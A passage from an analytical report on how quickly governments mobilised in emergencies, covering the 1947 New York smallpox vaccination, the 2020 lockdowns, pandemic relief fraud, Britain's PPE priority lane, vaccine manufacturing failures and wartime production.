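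While doses were scarce, states restricted who could have them, whereas New York in 1947 had urged everyone to get vaccinated, regardless of age, health or pregnancy. The states put health workers and nursing home residents first, followed by older people and then other groups. These rules probably slowed vaccination overall, because staff had to check eligibility and find enough people who qualified. But they sent the early doses to the people most likely to die. By late April about four in five Americans over 65 had received at least one dose, months before the country as a whole reached a similar level.

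Supply grew through the spring, and the federal government also sent doses directly to retail pharmacies, which already gave flu shots and had branches in most towns. Vaccinations peaked in mid-April at about 3.4 million doses a day. Every state had opened vaccination to all adults by 19 April.

The pace then fell to about half a million doses a day by early July, even though doses were plentiful. According to GAO, the government had acquired enough vaccine for 373 million people by September, more than the entire population. Yet at the end of that month about 35 percent of Americans had not had a dose. Children under 12, who were not yet eligible, made up roughly 14 percent of the population, so nearly 70 million eligible people were still unvaccinated.

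In polls by KFF, a health research organization, about one adult in seven said throughout 2021 that they would definitely not get the vaccine. That is around 36 million people, or half of the adults who remained unvaccinated. Some of the other half were undecided, and others had trouble getting time off work or reaching a clinic. A government can reach these people with better access, persuasion or employer requirements, and vaccinations did pick up again that August as the Delta variant spread. But more factories or freezers would have done little to raise coverage after May.

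### Comparing the two campaigns

The table gives each campaign's pace in daily doses per thousand residents. The row for January 2021 shows deliveries, which are an upper limit on vaccinations. The first row uses Weinstein's statement that the city took six months to vaccinate 800,000 people in 1902, when it had about 3.5 million residents.

| Place and period | Doses per day | Per thousand residents |
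|---|---|---|
| New York City, six months of 1902 | 4,400 | 1.3 |
| New York City, 4 April to 2 May 1947, official total | 219,000 | 28 |
| The same period, Sepkowitz's total | 86,000 | 11 |
| New York City, 17 April 1947 | 500,000 | 64 |
| United States, 14 to 31 December 2020 | 156,000 | 0.5 |
| New York City, 15 December 2020 to 14 January 2021 | 9,800 | 1.1 |
| United States, late January 2021, deliveries | 1.2 million | 3.7 |
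| United States, peak in mid-April 2021 | 3.4 million | 10 |

Even by the lowest count, New York gave slightly more doses a day per resident, averaged over four weeks in 1947, than the United States did at its peak in 2021. The gap in full vaccinations is wider because most Americans needed two doses. The peak American rate was enough to fully vaccinate about five of every thousand residents a day.

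Much of the difference came from New York already having the vaccine. To match the city's pace of 17 April 1947, the United States would have needed about 21 million doses a day, which was as many as it received in two and a half weeks in late January 2021. New York could also draw on military stocks from across the country because it was the only large city that needed them. In 2021 every American city and most of the world wanted the same doses at once.

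However, having an existing vaccine that needs only one dose and simple storage does not guarantee speed. New York also had these advantages in 1902, but it vaccinated people at close to the slow pace of its first month with the COVID-19 vaccines.

Public trust is one plausible reason 1947 went better. The historian Judith Leavitt told City & State that many residents trusted the government after the Second World War, and that Weinstein kept vaccination voluntary. Many had also been vaccinated in the armed forces. History of Vaccines adds that people knew what smallpox could do, and credits Weinstein with being open with the public. He was open about the danger of the disease but much less so about the vaccine. He told residents that vaccination was "painless", and the city never explained why it had run out of doses. That approach would be riskier today, when a few reports of rare complications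 can damage confidence in a whole campaign, as they did with the swine flu vaccine in 1976.

The strength of the evidence for this trust depends partly on the disputed vaccination total. If the city vaccinated 6.35 million people, about 81 percent of residents came forward within a month, and Weinstein thought many of the rest knew they were already immune. If it vaccinated 2.5 million, only about 32 percent came forward. The clinics closed soon after the outbreak ended, so nobody found out how many of the remaining residents would have refused.

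## How quickly did work and daily life change in spring 2020?

In March 2020 governments across the world imposed lockdowns, closing schools and workplaces and telling people to leave home only for essential reasons. No other mobilization in this report reached so many people so soon after the decision to act. Unlike a vaccination campaign, a lockdown doesn't have to wait for doses or anything else to be manufactured.

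*A Global Panel Database of Pandemic Policies* (Hale, Angrist and colleagues) describes the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, for which more than 400 volunteers recorded the daily policies of over 180 countries. Our World in Data's *Stay-at-home requirements during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) explains how the tracker rates stay-at-home rules. A 1 means the government recommends staying home, a 2 means it requires people to stay home except for exercise, groceries and other essential trips, and a 3 means it allows almost no exceptions. The scale is coarse enough that Britain and France both scored 2 that spring, although only the French had to complete a form before going out.

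### From the first warning to the order

Local health officials in China received the first notification of the disease on 27 December 2019, and Wuhan locked down 27 days later, on 23 January, according to *Indirect implications of COVID-19 prevention strategies on non-communicable diseases*.

Other governments took longer. The table counts from 10 January, when researchers published the virus's genetic sequence. Most of the dates come from *Impact of the stringency of lockdown measures on covid-19*, and California's comes from *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19*.

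| Place | Lockdown | Days since 10 January |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 9 March | 59 |
| Spain | 14 March | 64 |
| Austria | 16 March | 66 |
| France | 17 March | 67 |
| California | 19 March | 69 |
| Germany | 23 March | 73 |
| United Kingdom | 23 March | 73 |

Counting from Wuhan's lockdown would take 13 days off each row. Nearly all other American states followed California within two or three weeks, but a few, including Arkansas, never ordered people to stay home.

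Hale and colleagues found that most governments moved to a high level of response within the same two weeks in mid-March. Most did so before their tenth COVID-19 death, and many before their tenth recorded case. Governments were probably watching their neighbors, since the dates would have been more spread out if each had reacted to its own outbreak.

In Britain, health officials raised their rating of the risk to the public from "very low" to "low" on 22 January, according to *COVID-19 Resurgence*. On 12 March the government asked people with symptoms to stay home for a week. Britain, like the United States, had too few tests, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* found that this shortage had hidden how far the virus had spread. By 13 March it was clear that Britain had several times more cases than officials had thought. The government advised social distancing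 on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March.

If the advice of 16 March was the decision to act at scale, recognition took 66 days, or nine-tenths of the time from the publication of the sequence to the lockdown. Build time was close to zero, and coverage seems to have taken days. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022) found in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* that the growth of confirmed cases in England slowed sharply between 20 and 23 March. Symptoms take about five days to appear and testing adds more time, so many people had probably changed their behavior by 16 March or even earlier.

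### Fear or orders?

Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, counted customers' visits to 2.25 million businesses using location data from almost 45 million phones, about a tenth of the devices in the United States. Visits fell by 60 percent between the start of March and the week of 12 April, and much of the drop came before most stay-at-home orders.

Rising infections caused both fear and stay-at-home orders, so their effects are difficult to separate. In a simple comparison of places and weeks with and without an order, orders seemed to cut visits by about half. The two economists then compared businesses in the same commuting zone but on opposite sides of a state or county border. In the Quad Cities, for example, the Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island had a stay-at-home order, while neighboring Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa did not. People on both sides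 faced about the same danger, so any difference in visits should come from the order. By this method, orders explained only about 7 of the 60 percentage points by which visits fell.

Other patterns in the data point to fear. Visits fell further in counties with more deaths, and customers moved from busy stores to quieter ones in the same industry. Imposing an order cut visits by about 8 percent, and lifting one raised them by only 5 percent. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Research update drivers of economic decline* reports that the effect of orders was still modest after adding data from later in the pandemic.

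Gupta and colleagues (2020), as summarized by Goolsbee and Syverson, found a much larger effect. They used the government's monthly employment survey and attributed 60 percent of the fall in employment to states' social distancing policies, but could not rule out that employment had started to fall before the policies took effect. *The short-term economic consequences of COVID-19* cites a study of unemployment claims whose result falls in between. It found that stay-at-home orders added to unemployment that would have risen anyway. The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. For example, a restaurant that has lost half its customers might keep its staff until an order closes the dining room.

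The border comparison controls for fear better, but it probably misses part of what governments did, because it cancels out anything that people on both sides share. If Iowans stayed home because they saw Illinois lock down and took it as a sign of danger, the method counts their response as voluntary. The 7 points are therefore best read as the effect of the legal requirement to stay home. The effect of all government warnings combined was probably larger.

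### The move to remote work

Americans worked about 7 percent of paid days at home in 2019, according to SQ Magazine, which cites a long-running survey by three economists. The survey's latest results, in *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), show how much the shift to working from home depended on education.

| Share of paid days worked at home | 2020 | 2023 | 2026 |
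|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 31% | 20% | 19% |
| One to three years of college | 39% | 26% | 23% |
| Four-year degree | 55% | 35% | 31% |
| Graduate degree | 59% | 36% | 33% |

The survey began in May 2020, so it cannot date the jump to a particular week. Because it is conducted online, it may also include too many people who are comfortable with technology, especially among the less educated. Even so, the change was large. Barrero and colleagues calculate that the permanent increase equals almost 40 years of growth at the pre-pandemic rate.

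This shift relied on latent capacity. Most office workers already had a computer and home broadband. Many employers kept their files and software on cloud servers that staff could reach from anywhere, and video calls could replace meetings. An office in 1990 could have sent everyone home just as quickly, but much of its work would have stopped.

Nurses, builders, factory workers and shop staff could not work from home. When England began to ease its lockdown on 11 May, people who couldn't work remotely were the first to go back. Care homes were the most serious gap in the lockdown's protection, because their residents were among the people most likely to die and staff could not wash or feed them from a distance. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* that infections in English care homes kept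 rising after the lockdown began and peaked between 31 March and 20 April, depending on the region. Care homes accounted for about 28 percent of England's COVID-19 deaths by August.

Remote work has lasted much longer than the stay-at-home orders. Americans still worked about 26 percent of paid days at home in July 2026. Over the previous year, 12 percent of full-time employees were fully remote, 26 percent split their time and 62 percent worked entirely on site. Some surveys give different figures, but Buckman, Barrero and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Work from Home*, found that the gaps shrink greatly when the surveys use the same question and cover the same kinds of workers.

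### What a week's delay cost

While an epidemic is growing, each day of delay multiplies the number of people infected. Arnold and colleagues estimate that confirmed cases in England at first grew by a factor of about 1.21 a day. Over a week, that comes to

1.21<sup>7</sup> ≈ 3.8.

If the government had taken every step a week earlier, the first wave would therefore have been about a quarter of its actual size. Acting two weeks earlier would have cut it to about one-fourteenth. Their simulations gave similar results, with 74 percent fewer cases for one week and 93 percent fewer for two. Acting a week earlier could also have shortened the lockdown from 69 days to 35.

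The table compares several such estimates. The Italian one comes from *Excess Deaths and Hospital Admissions for COVID-19 Due to a Late Implementation*, and the American ones come from a study by Pei and colleagues, which Arnold and colleagues cite.

| Place and study | Timing of measures | Change in first-wave deaths |
|---|---|---|
| England, Arnold and colleagues | One week earlier | 34,000 fewer (74%) |
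| England, Arnold and colleagues | Two weeks earlier | 43,000 fewer (93%) |
| England, Knock and colleagues | One week earlier | 23,000 fewer (47%) |
| England, Knock and colleagues | One week later | 84,000 more (173%) |
| Italy | One week earlier | 12,800 fewer (44%) |
| United States, Pei and colleagues | One week earlier | 54% fewer |
| United States, Pei and colleagues | Two weeks earlier | 89% fewer |

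For England, the lower estimate of lives saved is more believable. Arnold and colleagues assume that deaths would have fallen by the same proportion as confirmed cases, though they acknowledge that the measures would have worked less well in care homes. Knock and colleagues model care homes separately and fit their model to hospital admissions, blood tests and other data. They estimate that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths from 48,600 to between 15,900 and 38,400, which is still a wide range.

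All these estimates assume that people would have responded to the same measures in the same way on a different date. That is doubtful if fear drove much of the response. England recorded its first death only on 5 March, so advice on 9 March to keep apart might have persuaded fewer people. The estimate for a later lockdown is probably too high, because people would have become more careful as deaths rose, even without an order. Knock and colleagues add that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government had also acted sooner in the autumn.

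The 23,000 figure became controversial when the Inquiry's executive summary said modeling had "established" it as the effect of an earlier mandatory lockdown. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry* objected that this overstated the certainty. The regulator had confirmed with Neil Ferguson, one of the modelers, that the calculation moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, conceded that the word was "too definitive" but stood by the finding that the lockdown came a week late, which he said rested on all the evidence.

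### Were infections already falling?

Wood (2020), in *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, argues that the British epidemic had turned before the lockdown, since fatal infections were already falling before 24 March, its first full day. Wood worked backward from deaths, which hospitals recorded more reliably than infections. People who died of COVID-19 typically did so a little over three weeks after infection. British deaths had peaked by 10 April, according to Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, which puts the peak in fatal infections very roughly in the middle of March. The delay varies widely between patients, so Wood's model spreads each day's deaths over many possible dates of infection. In Sweden, which never had a full lockdown, fatal infections started to fall only a day or two later than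 in Britain.

Knock and colleagues concluded the opposite, that only national lockdowns consistently made the epidemic shrink. But their model lets the trend in transmission change only on the dates of major policy changes, which makes it harder to detect a change between those dates. When Wood removed a similar restriction from an earlier model, it reproduced his own result.

If Wood is right, the lockdown order mattered less than its supporters think, but speed mattered just as much, because the same voluntary changes a week earlier would still have saved many lives. The Inquiry thinks that earlier advice might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

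### Compliance over time, and the dispute over harms

Unlike patching a computer, staying home is a defense that people have to choose again every day. The Inquiry credits the "Stay At Home" campaign with strong compliance in the first lockdown. It says that complicated local rules, and reports that ministers and advisers had broken the rules, later damaged public confidence.

It is hard to measure how much compliance fell, because the rules changed too. Knock and colleagues estimate that each infected person in England passed the virus to an average of 0.68 others midway through the first lockdown and 0.88 midway through the second, in November. Without the immunity people had gained from the first wave, the second figure would have been about 1.05, and infections would probably have kept growing. Lower compliance may explain little of the difference, because schools and some workplaces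 stayed open in November and a more contagious variant was beginning to spread.

Critics argue that the lockdowns did more harm than good. Wood estimates that a barely controlled epidemic would have cost Britain about 3 million years of life. He compares this with 9 million years lost as the gap in life expectancy between richer and poorer Britons widened after the 2008 financial crisis, a smaller economic shock. He also cites a projection of up to £660 billion in extra government borrowing. That is £220,000 for each of those 3 million years, while Britain usually pays no more than £30,000 per year of life when it approves a drug. UnHerd (2025) points to Sweden, which had one of the lowest excess death rates in western Europe. Its economy shrank by 2.9 percent in 2020, compared with 9.9 percent in Britain.

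The Inquiry concluded that the lockdowns "undoubtedly saved lives" and that without the first one the loss of life would have been unacceptable. Wood's comparison also depends on its assumptions. He assumed that the virus killed 0.6 percent of the people it infected, but Knock and colleagues put the early rate in England at 1 percent, which would raise his 3 million years to about 5 million. It is also hard to know how much of the widening gap after 2008 came from the crisis.

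More importantly, he calculates as if the government's response caused the whole economic shock. In the United States, most of the fall in shopping was voluntary. A study that Goolsbee and Syverson cite found that employment collapsed in the South Korean regions with the worst outbreaks, even though the country had no large lockdowns. Some of the British borrowing also paid for relief, which reduced the hardship that Wood fears despite losses to fraud.

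Sweden's record is good evidence that advice can achieve a great deal where people follow it, but we can't infer from it what would have happened in a country where they didn't. Chicago Booth reports that Syverson warned against reading his results to mean that lockdowns are useless. A person who feels safe enough to go out may still infect others, and an order can prevent some of those trips even if it adds little to the total fall in shopping.

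The case for acting early is therefore stronger than the case for keeping legal restrictions in place for months. According to the Inquiry, when the four British governments entered the first lockdown, none had a strategy for leaving it.

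## What did emergency speed cost in waste, fraud and safety?

The lockdowns of 2020 cut off many people's income within days, and governments hurried to replace it. The United States put more than $5 trillion into pandemic relief, and thieves stole a large share of the money in some programs because officials had stopped checking who was applying. Other mobilizations lost money or lives because officials trusted untested suppliers, used factories that weren't ready, or prepared for a threat that never came. Sometimes the hurried defense was faulty, as with the first patches for Spectre.

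Speed required these losses only if avoiding them would have taken longer. Some of the missing checks would have delayed protection by months, but others would have taken a few days or no time.

### Paying first and checking later

In March 2020 Congress extended unemployment benefits to self-employed and gig workers. The law required states to take applicants' word for their work history and eligibility. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that fraud in all unemployment programs totaled $100 billion to $135 billion between April 2020 and May 2023, or 11 to 15 percent of the benefits paid. States had recovered only $1.2 billion in fraudulent payments.

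GAO examined a sample of payments, matched them against other federal databases and used a statistical model to estimate the total. The Labor Department, which oversees the programs, said the estimate was probably too high. GAO replied that its range allowed for sampling error and that it had checked the result against several sources. Half of GAO's low estimate would still be about 40 times what the states recovered.

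States added checks during the program. GAO's *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance* (2024) surveyed state officials and found that 35 percent of states reported verifying government-issued IDs in the new program in April 2020, rising to 85 percent at the peak. But some states applied new checks only to new claims, so thieves already receiving benefits could keep collecting them.

The Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) gave small businesses loans that the government would forgive if they met certain conditions. Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, looked for four main warning signs:

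- a business that no state had registered;
- several loans to one home address;
- pay per worker far above the local average for the industry;
- a number of jobs that contradicted the borrower's application to another relief program.

*Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin* (2022) identified 1.41 million loans worth $64.2 billion as suspicious by these measures, and $117.3 billion by a broader one. Warning signs don't prove fraud, but some of the patterns are hard to explain innocently. In downtown Chicago, for example, 938 borrowers each received exactly $20,000 for "miscellaneous crop farming".

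Haste explains only part of the suspicious lending. Among online lenders, it was four times as high in 2021 as at the start of the program, when businesses needed money most urgently. Square and Intuit, two online lenders that already knew many of their customers, had some of the lowest rates of suspicious loans, so a lender could be both quick and careful.

The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee's *Fraud Prevention Alert* describes a test of how long one missing identity check would have taken. The committee, a group of federal inspectors general, drew a random sample of 662,000 records of people who had received PPP loans, disaster loans or pandemic unemployment benefits. It asked the Social Security Administration whether the names, Social Security numbers and any dates of birth matched, and the agency answered in less than a week. About 4 percent of the records failed, and the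 committee estimated that $79 billion had gone to people using stolen or invalid numbers. Some of the failures were probably misspelled names, but a thief with all of a victim's details would have passed.

The sample was only about 1 percent of the 67.5 million funded applications. But even at that pace, the agency could have checked one record for each of the first 1.7 million PPP loans in about 18 days. Lenders issued those loans in 14 days, so the last borrowers would have waited about four days longer. *Statement of Kenneth R. Dieffenbach* (2026) describes software, not available in 2020, that can screen about 20,000 applications a second, fast enough to get through all 67.5 million in an hour.

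Agencies need a legal agreement before they can share such data, and negotiating one could have taken much longer than the matching. An identity check would therefore have been quick in April 2020 only if agencies had negotiated the agreement beforehand.

### Britain's priority lane

Britain needed masks, gowns and gloves in March 2020, when most of the world was trying to buy them. The health department awarded all of its roughly 400 contracts for personal protective equipment (PPE) without competition. It also created a High Priority Lane, first called the VIP lane, for offers that came through ministers, members of Parliament and senior officials.

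The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, reported in November 2020 that about one in ten suppliers in the lane had won a contract, compared with fewer than one in a hundred outside it. *Module 5 Report* (Hallett, 2026) gives later figures from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. The percentages in the last row are calculated from that report's counts.

| | High Priority Lane | Other offers |
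|---|---|---|
| Suppliers that offered PPE | 430 | 15,194 |
| Suppliers that won contracts | 54 (13%) | 160 (1%) |
| Contracts directly with a manufacturer | 11% | 28% |
| Contracts with a confirmed quality problem | 21 of 117 (18%) | 19 of 257 (7%) |

Officials who ran the lane told the Inquiry that its offers were larger and more credible, which would explain their higher success rate. The last two rows are evidence against that account, although some of the data are missing. Hallett also found that nearly two-thirds of the people who referred successful suppliers had not checked them. Lane contracts also cost more per item, but this is weaker evidence because the government signed many of them early, when prices were highest.

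Hallett found no corruption in the final decisions to award contracts, but she did find that lane suppliers were favored with faster replies, their own caseworkers and more chances to improve their offers. In January 2022 the High Court ruled that the lane had unlawfully treated suppliers unequally, though the judge thought the two companies in the case would very likely have earned priority on their merits. Courthouse News reports that a third company, PPE Medpro, received contracts worth more than £200 million after a referral through the lane. In October 2025 the High Court ordered PPE Medpro to repay about £122 million for gowns that it had not shown to be sterile.

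The government dropped two safeguards here, normal competition and judging every offer by the same criteria. Normal competition might have lost many offers, because officials considered an offer stale after two weeks. Using the same criteria would have added little or no delay. It might even have saved time, because the VIP lane took 38 staff, chosen for their experience, away from the other offers. An internal update in April 2020 warned that "VIP escalation is obstructing progress of more viable opportunities".

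Britain wasted almost £10 billion of the £14.9 billion it spent on PPE. The lane's contracts totalled £4.2 billion, so they could account for less than half of that waste at most. In its 2020–21 accounts, the health department wrote down the value of its PPE by about £8.7 billion, more than half of it because market prices fell after it had bought. A buyer who needs masks during an emergency has to pay emergency prices, but could have bought them beforehand. Hallett blames poor stockpiles, missing plans and outdated data systems for much of the waste.

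### Starting production before the factory was ready

Emergent BioSolutions won a $628 million contract in May 2020 to make COVID-19 vaccines for Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca at its plant in Baltimore. In April, federal inspectors had already found poorly trained staff and weak protection against contamination. On 11 June the FDA told the company it was not ready for commercial production, but it started anyway in late July, according to *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report by the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis.

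Bacteria and other microbes spoiled several batches that autumn. In March 2021 Emergent reported that material from AstraZeneca's vaccine had contaminated Johnson & Johnson's. The government halted production from April to July. Quality failures continued after the restart, and wasted doses eventually totaled 525 million, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022). Both documents come from Democrats who were criticizing the Trump administration's contract, but much of the evidence in them is from the companies' own emails and audits.

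The FDA still had to approve each batch before release, and that safeguard worked. Medical Xpress (2021) reported in April that nothing the plant had made for Johnson & Johnson had reached the public. The nearly 8 million doses Americans had received came from Europe. Just before an inspection, Emergent's staff had made the FDA's work harder by removing tags that marked suspect batches.

Starting later would probably have produced more usable vaccine. In the eight and a half months before the halt, the plant made about 480 million doses, or 56 million a month. The FDA eventually released about 180 million, while 240 million failed and 60 million expired in quarantine. A clean plant that worked at the same rate and lost nothing could have started five months later and still made 198 million good doses by the same date. This estimate is optimistic, because the four-month halt did not fix Emergent's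 problems. A different manufacturer might have been the better choice in May 2020, if one had spare capacity. Robert Kadlec, the health official responsible for emergency preparedness, later said nobody had told him about the April inspections before the award.

In 1955 a similar failure did reach the public. On 12 April researchers announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine worked, and the government licensed it the same day, after its advisers had deliberated for about two and a half hours. Manufacturers were supposed to kill the poliovirus in the vaccine with formaldehyde, but Cutter Laboratories, a California company, shipped about 120,000 doses from batches that still contained live virus. The doses permanently paralyzed 51 children and killed five. The infection also spread to relatives and neighbors, paralyzing another 113 people and killing five more.

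For the 1954 trial, each company had to make 11 batches in a row without live virus, and outside laboratories repeated the tests. After licensing the vaccine, the government dropped the consecutive-batch rule and relied mostly on the companies' own records. Cutter had found live virus in about a third of its batches, but it did not have to report the ones it threw away.

Delay would have been dangerous too. In the trial, paralysis struck about 57 of every 100,000 children who received a placebo and 16 of every 100,000 who received the vaccine. At those rates, a safeguard that left 400,000 children unvaccinated through the polio season would have caused about as much paralysis as Cutter did:

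400,000 × (57 − 16) / 100,000 = 164.

But the season usually peaked in late summer, so a few weeks' delay in April would have done much less harm. The government suspended the whole program on 7 May, tightened the tests and began to release vaccine again within weeks. It could have spent those weeks tightening the tests before the first injection.

### Vaccinating against an epidemic that never came

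In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a swine flu virus that scientists thought resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Tests showed that the virus had infected more than 200 others at the base. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. Vaccinations began on 1 October and reached about 45 million people, but swine flu did not spread beyond Fort Dix.

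The government suspended the campaign on 16 December because some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Investigators later estimated that the vaccine caused slightly less than one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 in all. About 30 vaccinated people with the syndrome died.

Making the vaccine was reasonable. The 1957 flu pandemic had killed about 70,000 Americans, so even a 2 percent chance of a repeat meant 1,400 expected deaths. But Ford had agreed in one decision to produce the vaccine and to give it to everyone. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the program for the next administration, criticized officials for not separating the two choices or setting a date to reconsider.

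Some experts had suggested storing the doses until the virus reappeared. Supporters of immediate vaccination answered that flu can cross a country in weeks and that people need about two weeks to develop immunity. That objection was serious in March but weaker by October, when the Southern Hemisphere had been through its winter without an outbreak. Waiting at that point would have delayed protection by several weeks if the virus had returned, and would have had no downside otherwise. Unlike the Y2K repairs, which prevented some failures, the swine flu vaccinations began months after the virus had disappeared.

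### Wartime waste and broken ships

The Senate set up a committee under Harry Truman in March 1941 to investigate defense contracts. Early on, it examined the Army's rush to build training camps. The Army had paid contractors their costs plus a fixed fee, which gave them little reason to economize, and Truman put the waste at about $100 million. Competitive bids would have required finished designs, which the Army didn't have when conscripts were about to arrive. The Army could have drawn them up in peacetime for very little money.

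The committee also found cheating that saved the country almost no time. In 1943 it reported that a Carnegie-Illinois mill had falsified strength tests on steel for ships, and that inspectors at a Wright Aeronautical plant in Ohio had passed defective aircraft engines. The tests were already in the production schedule, so reporting the results honestly would have delayed only the faulty products.

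Shipyards saved months on Liberty ships, the standard American cargo ships of World War II, by welding the hulls instead of riveting them, but some of the hulls cracked. A crack in a riveted hull often stops at the edge of a plate, but in a welded hull it can continue into the next one. The steel also became brittle in cold water, and sharp hatch corners gave cracks a place to start. A Navy board that studied 4,694 welded merchant ships of several types reported in 1946 that 970 had fractures. Eight ships were lost and 26 people died.

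Of all these cases, the cracked ships are the clearest example of a loss worth accepting. Shipbuilders did not yet know they needed a test for brittleness, so they had not dropped one. Returning to rivets would have taken a great deal of time in 1942, when submarines sank more than a thousand Allied ships. Shipyards instead continued production while they rounded the hatch corners and added riveted straps to stop cracks.

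### When is the loss worth it?

Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary in 2020, told the Inquiry that his approach had been to save lives first and "deal with any legal headaches later". Officials often had little choice. In March 2020 the Treasury approved a $20 million PPE purchase despite "deep discomfort" about the safety checks, because it had heard that only two weeks of stock remained.

A rough calculation shows why speed often wins. Suppose that a check would prevent a loss *L* but delay protection by *t* months, and that each month is worth *V*. The check is worth keeping if

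*L* > *V* × *t*.

Castillo and colleagues' estimates imply that earlier vaccination was worth $150 billion or more a month. At that rate, vaccinating people about six days earlier would be worth as much as all the money committed to Operation Warp Speed by September 2021, and vaccinating them about an hour and a half earlier would be worth the $330 million that Emergent received.

The same formula favors a check when *t* is small. Suppose verifying identities had delayed every relief payment by a week and stopped the full $79 billion in suspect payments. Dropping the check would then make sense only if the week's delay did more than $79 billion of harm. That is possible, since many people who had lost their jobs had no savings. But agencies could have paid the 96 percent of applicants whose details matched and held back only the rest. Good Morning America reports that Michael Horowitz, who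 chaired the accountability committee, called the decision to put speed first "the wrong choice."

The formula also leaves out how the response to one emergency affects the next. Hallett concluded that the High Priority Lane damaged trust in the government's whole response to the pandemic, and GAO warns that fraud erodes trust in government. After a scandal, people may refuse the next vaccine, or legislators may add so many rules to the next relief program that it arrives too late. Neither source measures this effect.

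The aftermath of the Cutter deaths suggests that trust can survive a disaster if the government acts quickly and openly. Officials had Cutter's vaccine withdrawn within a day or so of the first reports of paralysis. Most parents still had their children vaccinated, and US polio cases fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to under 6,000 in 1957. But those parents had seen polio every summer and could watch the cases fall, whereas the people vaccinated against swine flu in 1976 had taken a risk to avoid a disease that almost nobody caught.

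## Which conditions shortened the timelines?

Officials relaxed safeguards in many emergencies, but some of those safeguards had added months and others only days, so relaxed rules can't fully explain why some mobilizations were fast. A head start, early funding or a frightened public may have mattered more. The table compares the earlier cases, with an asterisk on each figure that depends on a judgment about when a stage began or ended.

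| Effort | Recognition time | Build time | Coverage time | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRAP vehicles | 26 months* | 5 months | 8–13 months* | Foreign designs, small orders already filled |
| Y2K, US federal systems | Just over 2 years* | 22 months, including coverage* | | About a third of critical systems already ready |
| DNS patch | Up to 2 months* | 14 weeks | 1–2 weeks | Some software already safe |
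| Post-quantum switch | Undisclosed | Largely complete before the warning | Over 4 years, planned | Published standards |
| US war production | 21 months* | 18 months* | About 2 years* | Factory surveys, British and French orders |
| Chain Home | 17 months* | 15 months | 30 months* | Existing radio technology |
| DEW Line | 53 months* | 41 months | 17 months* | Experiments during the delay |
| SAGE | 52 months* | 54 months | About 5 years | Whirlwind computer |
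| BMEWS | 35 months* | 29 months | 35 months | Plan shelved in 1955 |
| COVID-19 vaccines, US | 4 months* | 7 months | Almost 8 months* | Decades of mRNA research |
| Swine flu vaccine, 1976 | Under 2 months* | 6 months | Never reached most people | Existing flu vaccine factories |
| Smallpox, New York, 1947 | 30 days* | Near zero | 18 days, by the official count* | Vaccine in stock |
| Lockdown, England | 66 days* | Near zero | Days* | None needed |

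Eleven of these efforts have separate figures for recognition time and build time. The median recognition time was 17 months and the median build time was seven months, so people typically spent more than twice as long deciding as building.

Recognition took less than five months in the four health emergencies and the DNS case, and at least 17 months in every other case with a known date. Part of that gap comes from the choice of start date. The COVID-19 count begins in January 2020, but researchers were already designing vaccines against a related coronavirus by 2017. Counting from then would add about three years.

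### Two efforts that fell behind

Most of these cases are well known because they worked, or were at least finished. Even if nearly every famous success had early money, we can't tell whether it sped them up without knowing how many slow efforts had it too. American COVID-19 testing and Western shell production had many of the same advantages and still fell behind.

The FDA authorized a COVID-19 test from the CDC on 4 February 2020, 25 days after researchers published the virus's sequence. The CDC shipped kits to public health laboratories within days, but many laboratories could not get clear results. CDC scientists later found contamination in one component and a design flaw in another. Laboratories had to wait until 26 February for permission to leave out the component that was causing most of the trouble. Under the emergency rules, hospitals and universities needed FDA authorization before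 they could use their own tests. On 29 February the FDA let qualified laboratories start testing before it had reviewed their applications.

South Korea also authorized its first test on 4 February, through an emergency procedure it had created after a MERS outbreak in 2015. The test came from a private company, and other companies soon followed. By early March South Korea had tested about 100,000 people, while the United States, with more than six times the population, had tested a few thousand at most. South Korea had more people to test because it had a large known outbreak by then, but American doctors were also asking for tests they couldn't get.

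Shell production has been slow for much longer. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Ukrainian forces fired about 8,000 American 155 mm artillery shells a day, according to Task & Purpose. The United States was making about 14,000 a month, enough for less than two days at that rate. That year the Army planned to raise output to more than 100,000 a month.

The 2023 figures below come from *ASAP* (2023), a study by the Warsaw institute OSW. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from Minadeo's *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (2025). The last row comes from the Pentagon watchdog's *Evaluation of the DoW’s Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026), which Altman quotes at length in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (2026).

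| Date | US shells per month | Target at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | About 14,000 | None yet |
| September 2023 | 30,000 | 90,000 by early 2025 |
| Summer 2024 | 40,000 | 100,000 by late 2025 |
| July 2025 | 40,000 | 100,000 by spring 2026 |
| March 2026 | 36,000 | 100,000, overdue since October 2025 |

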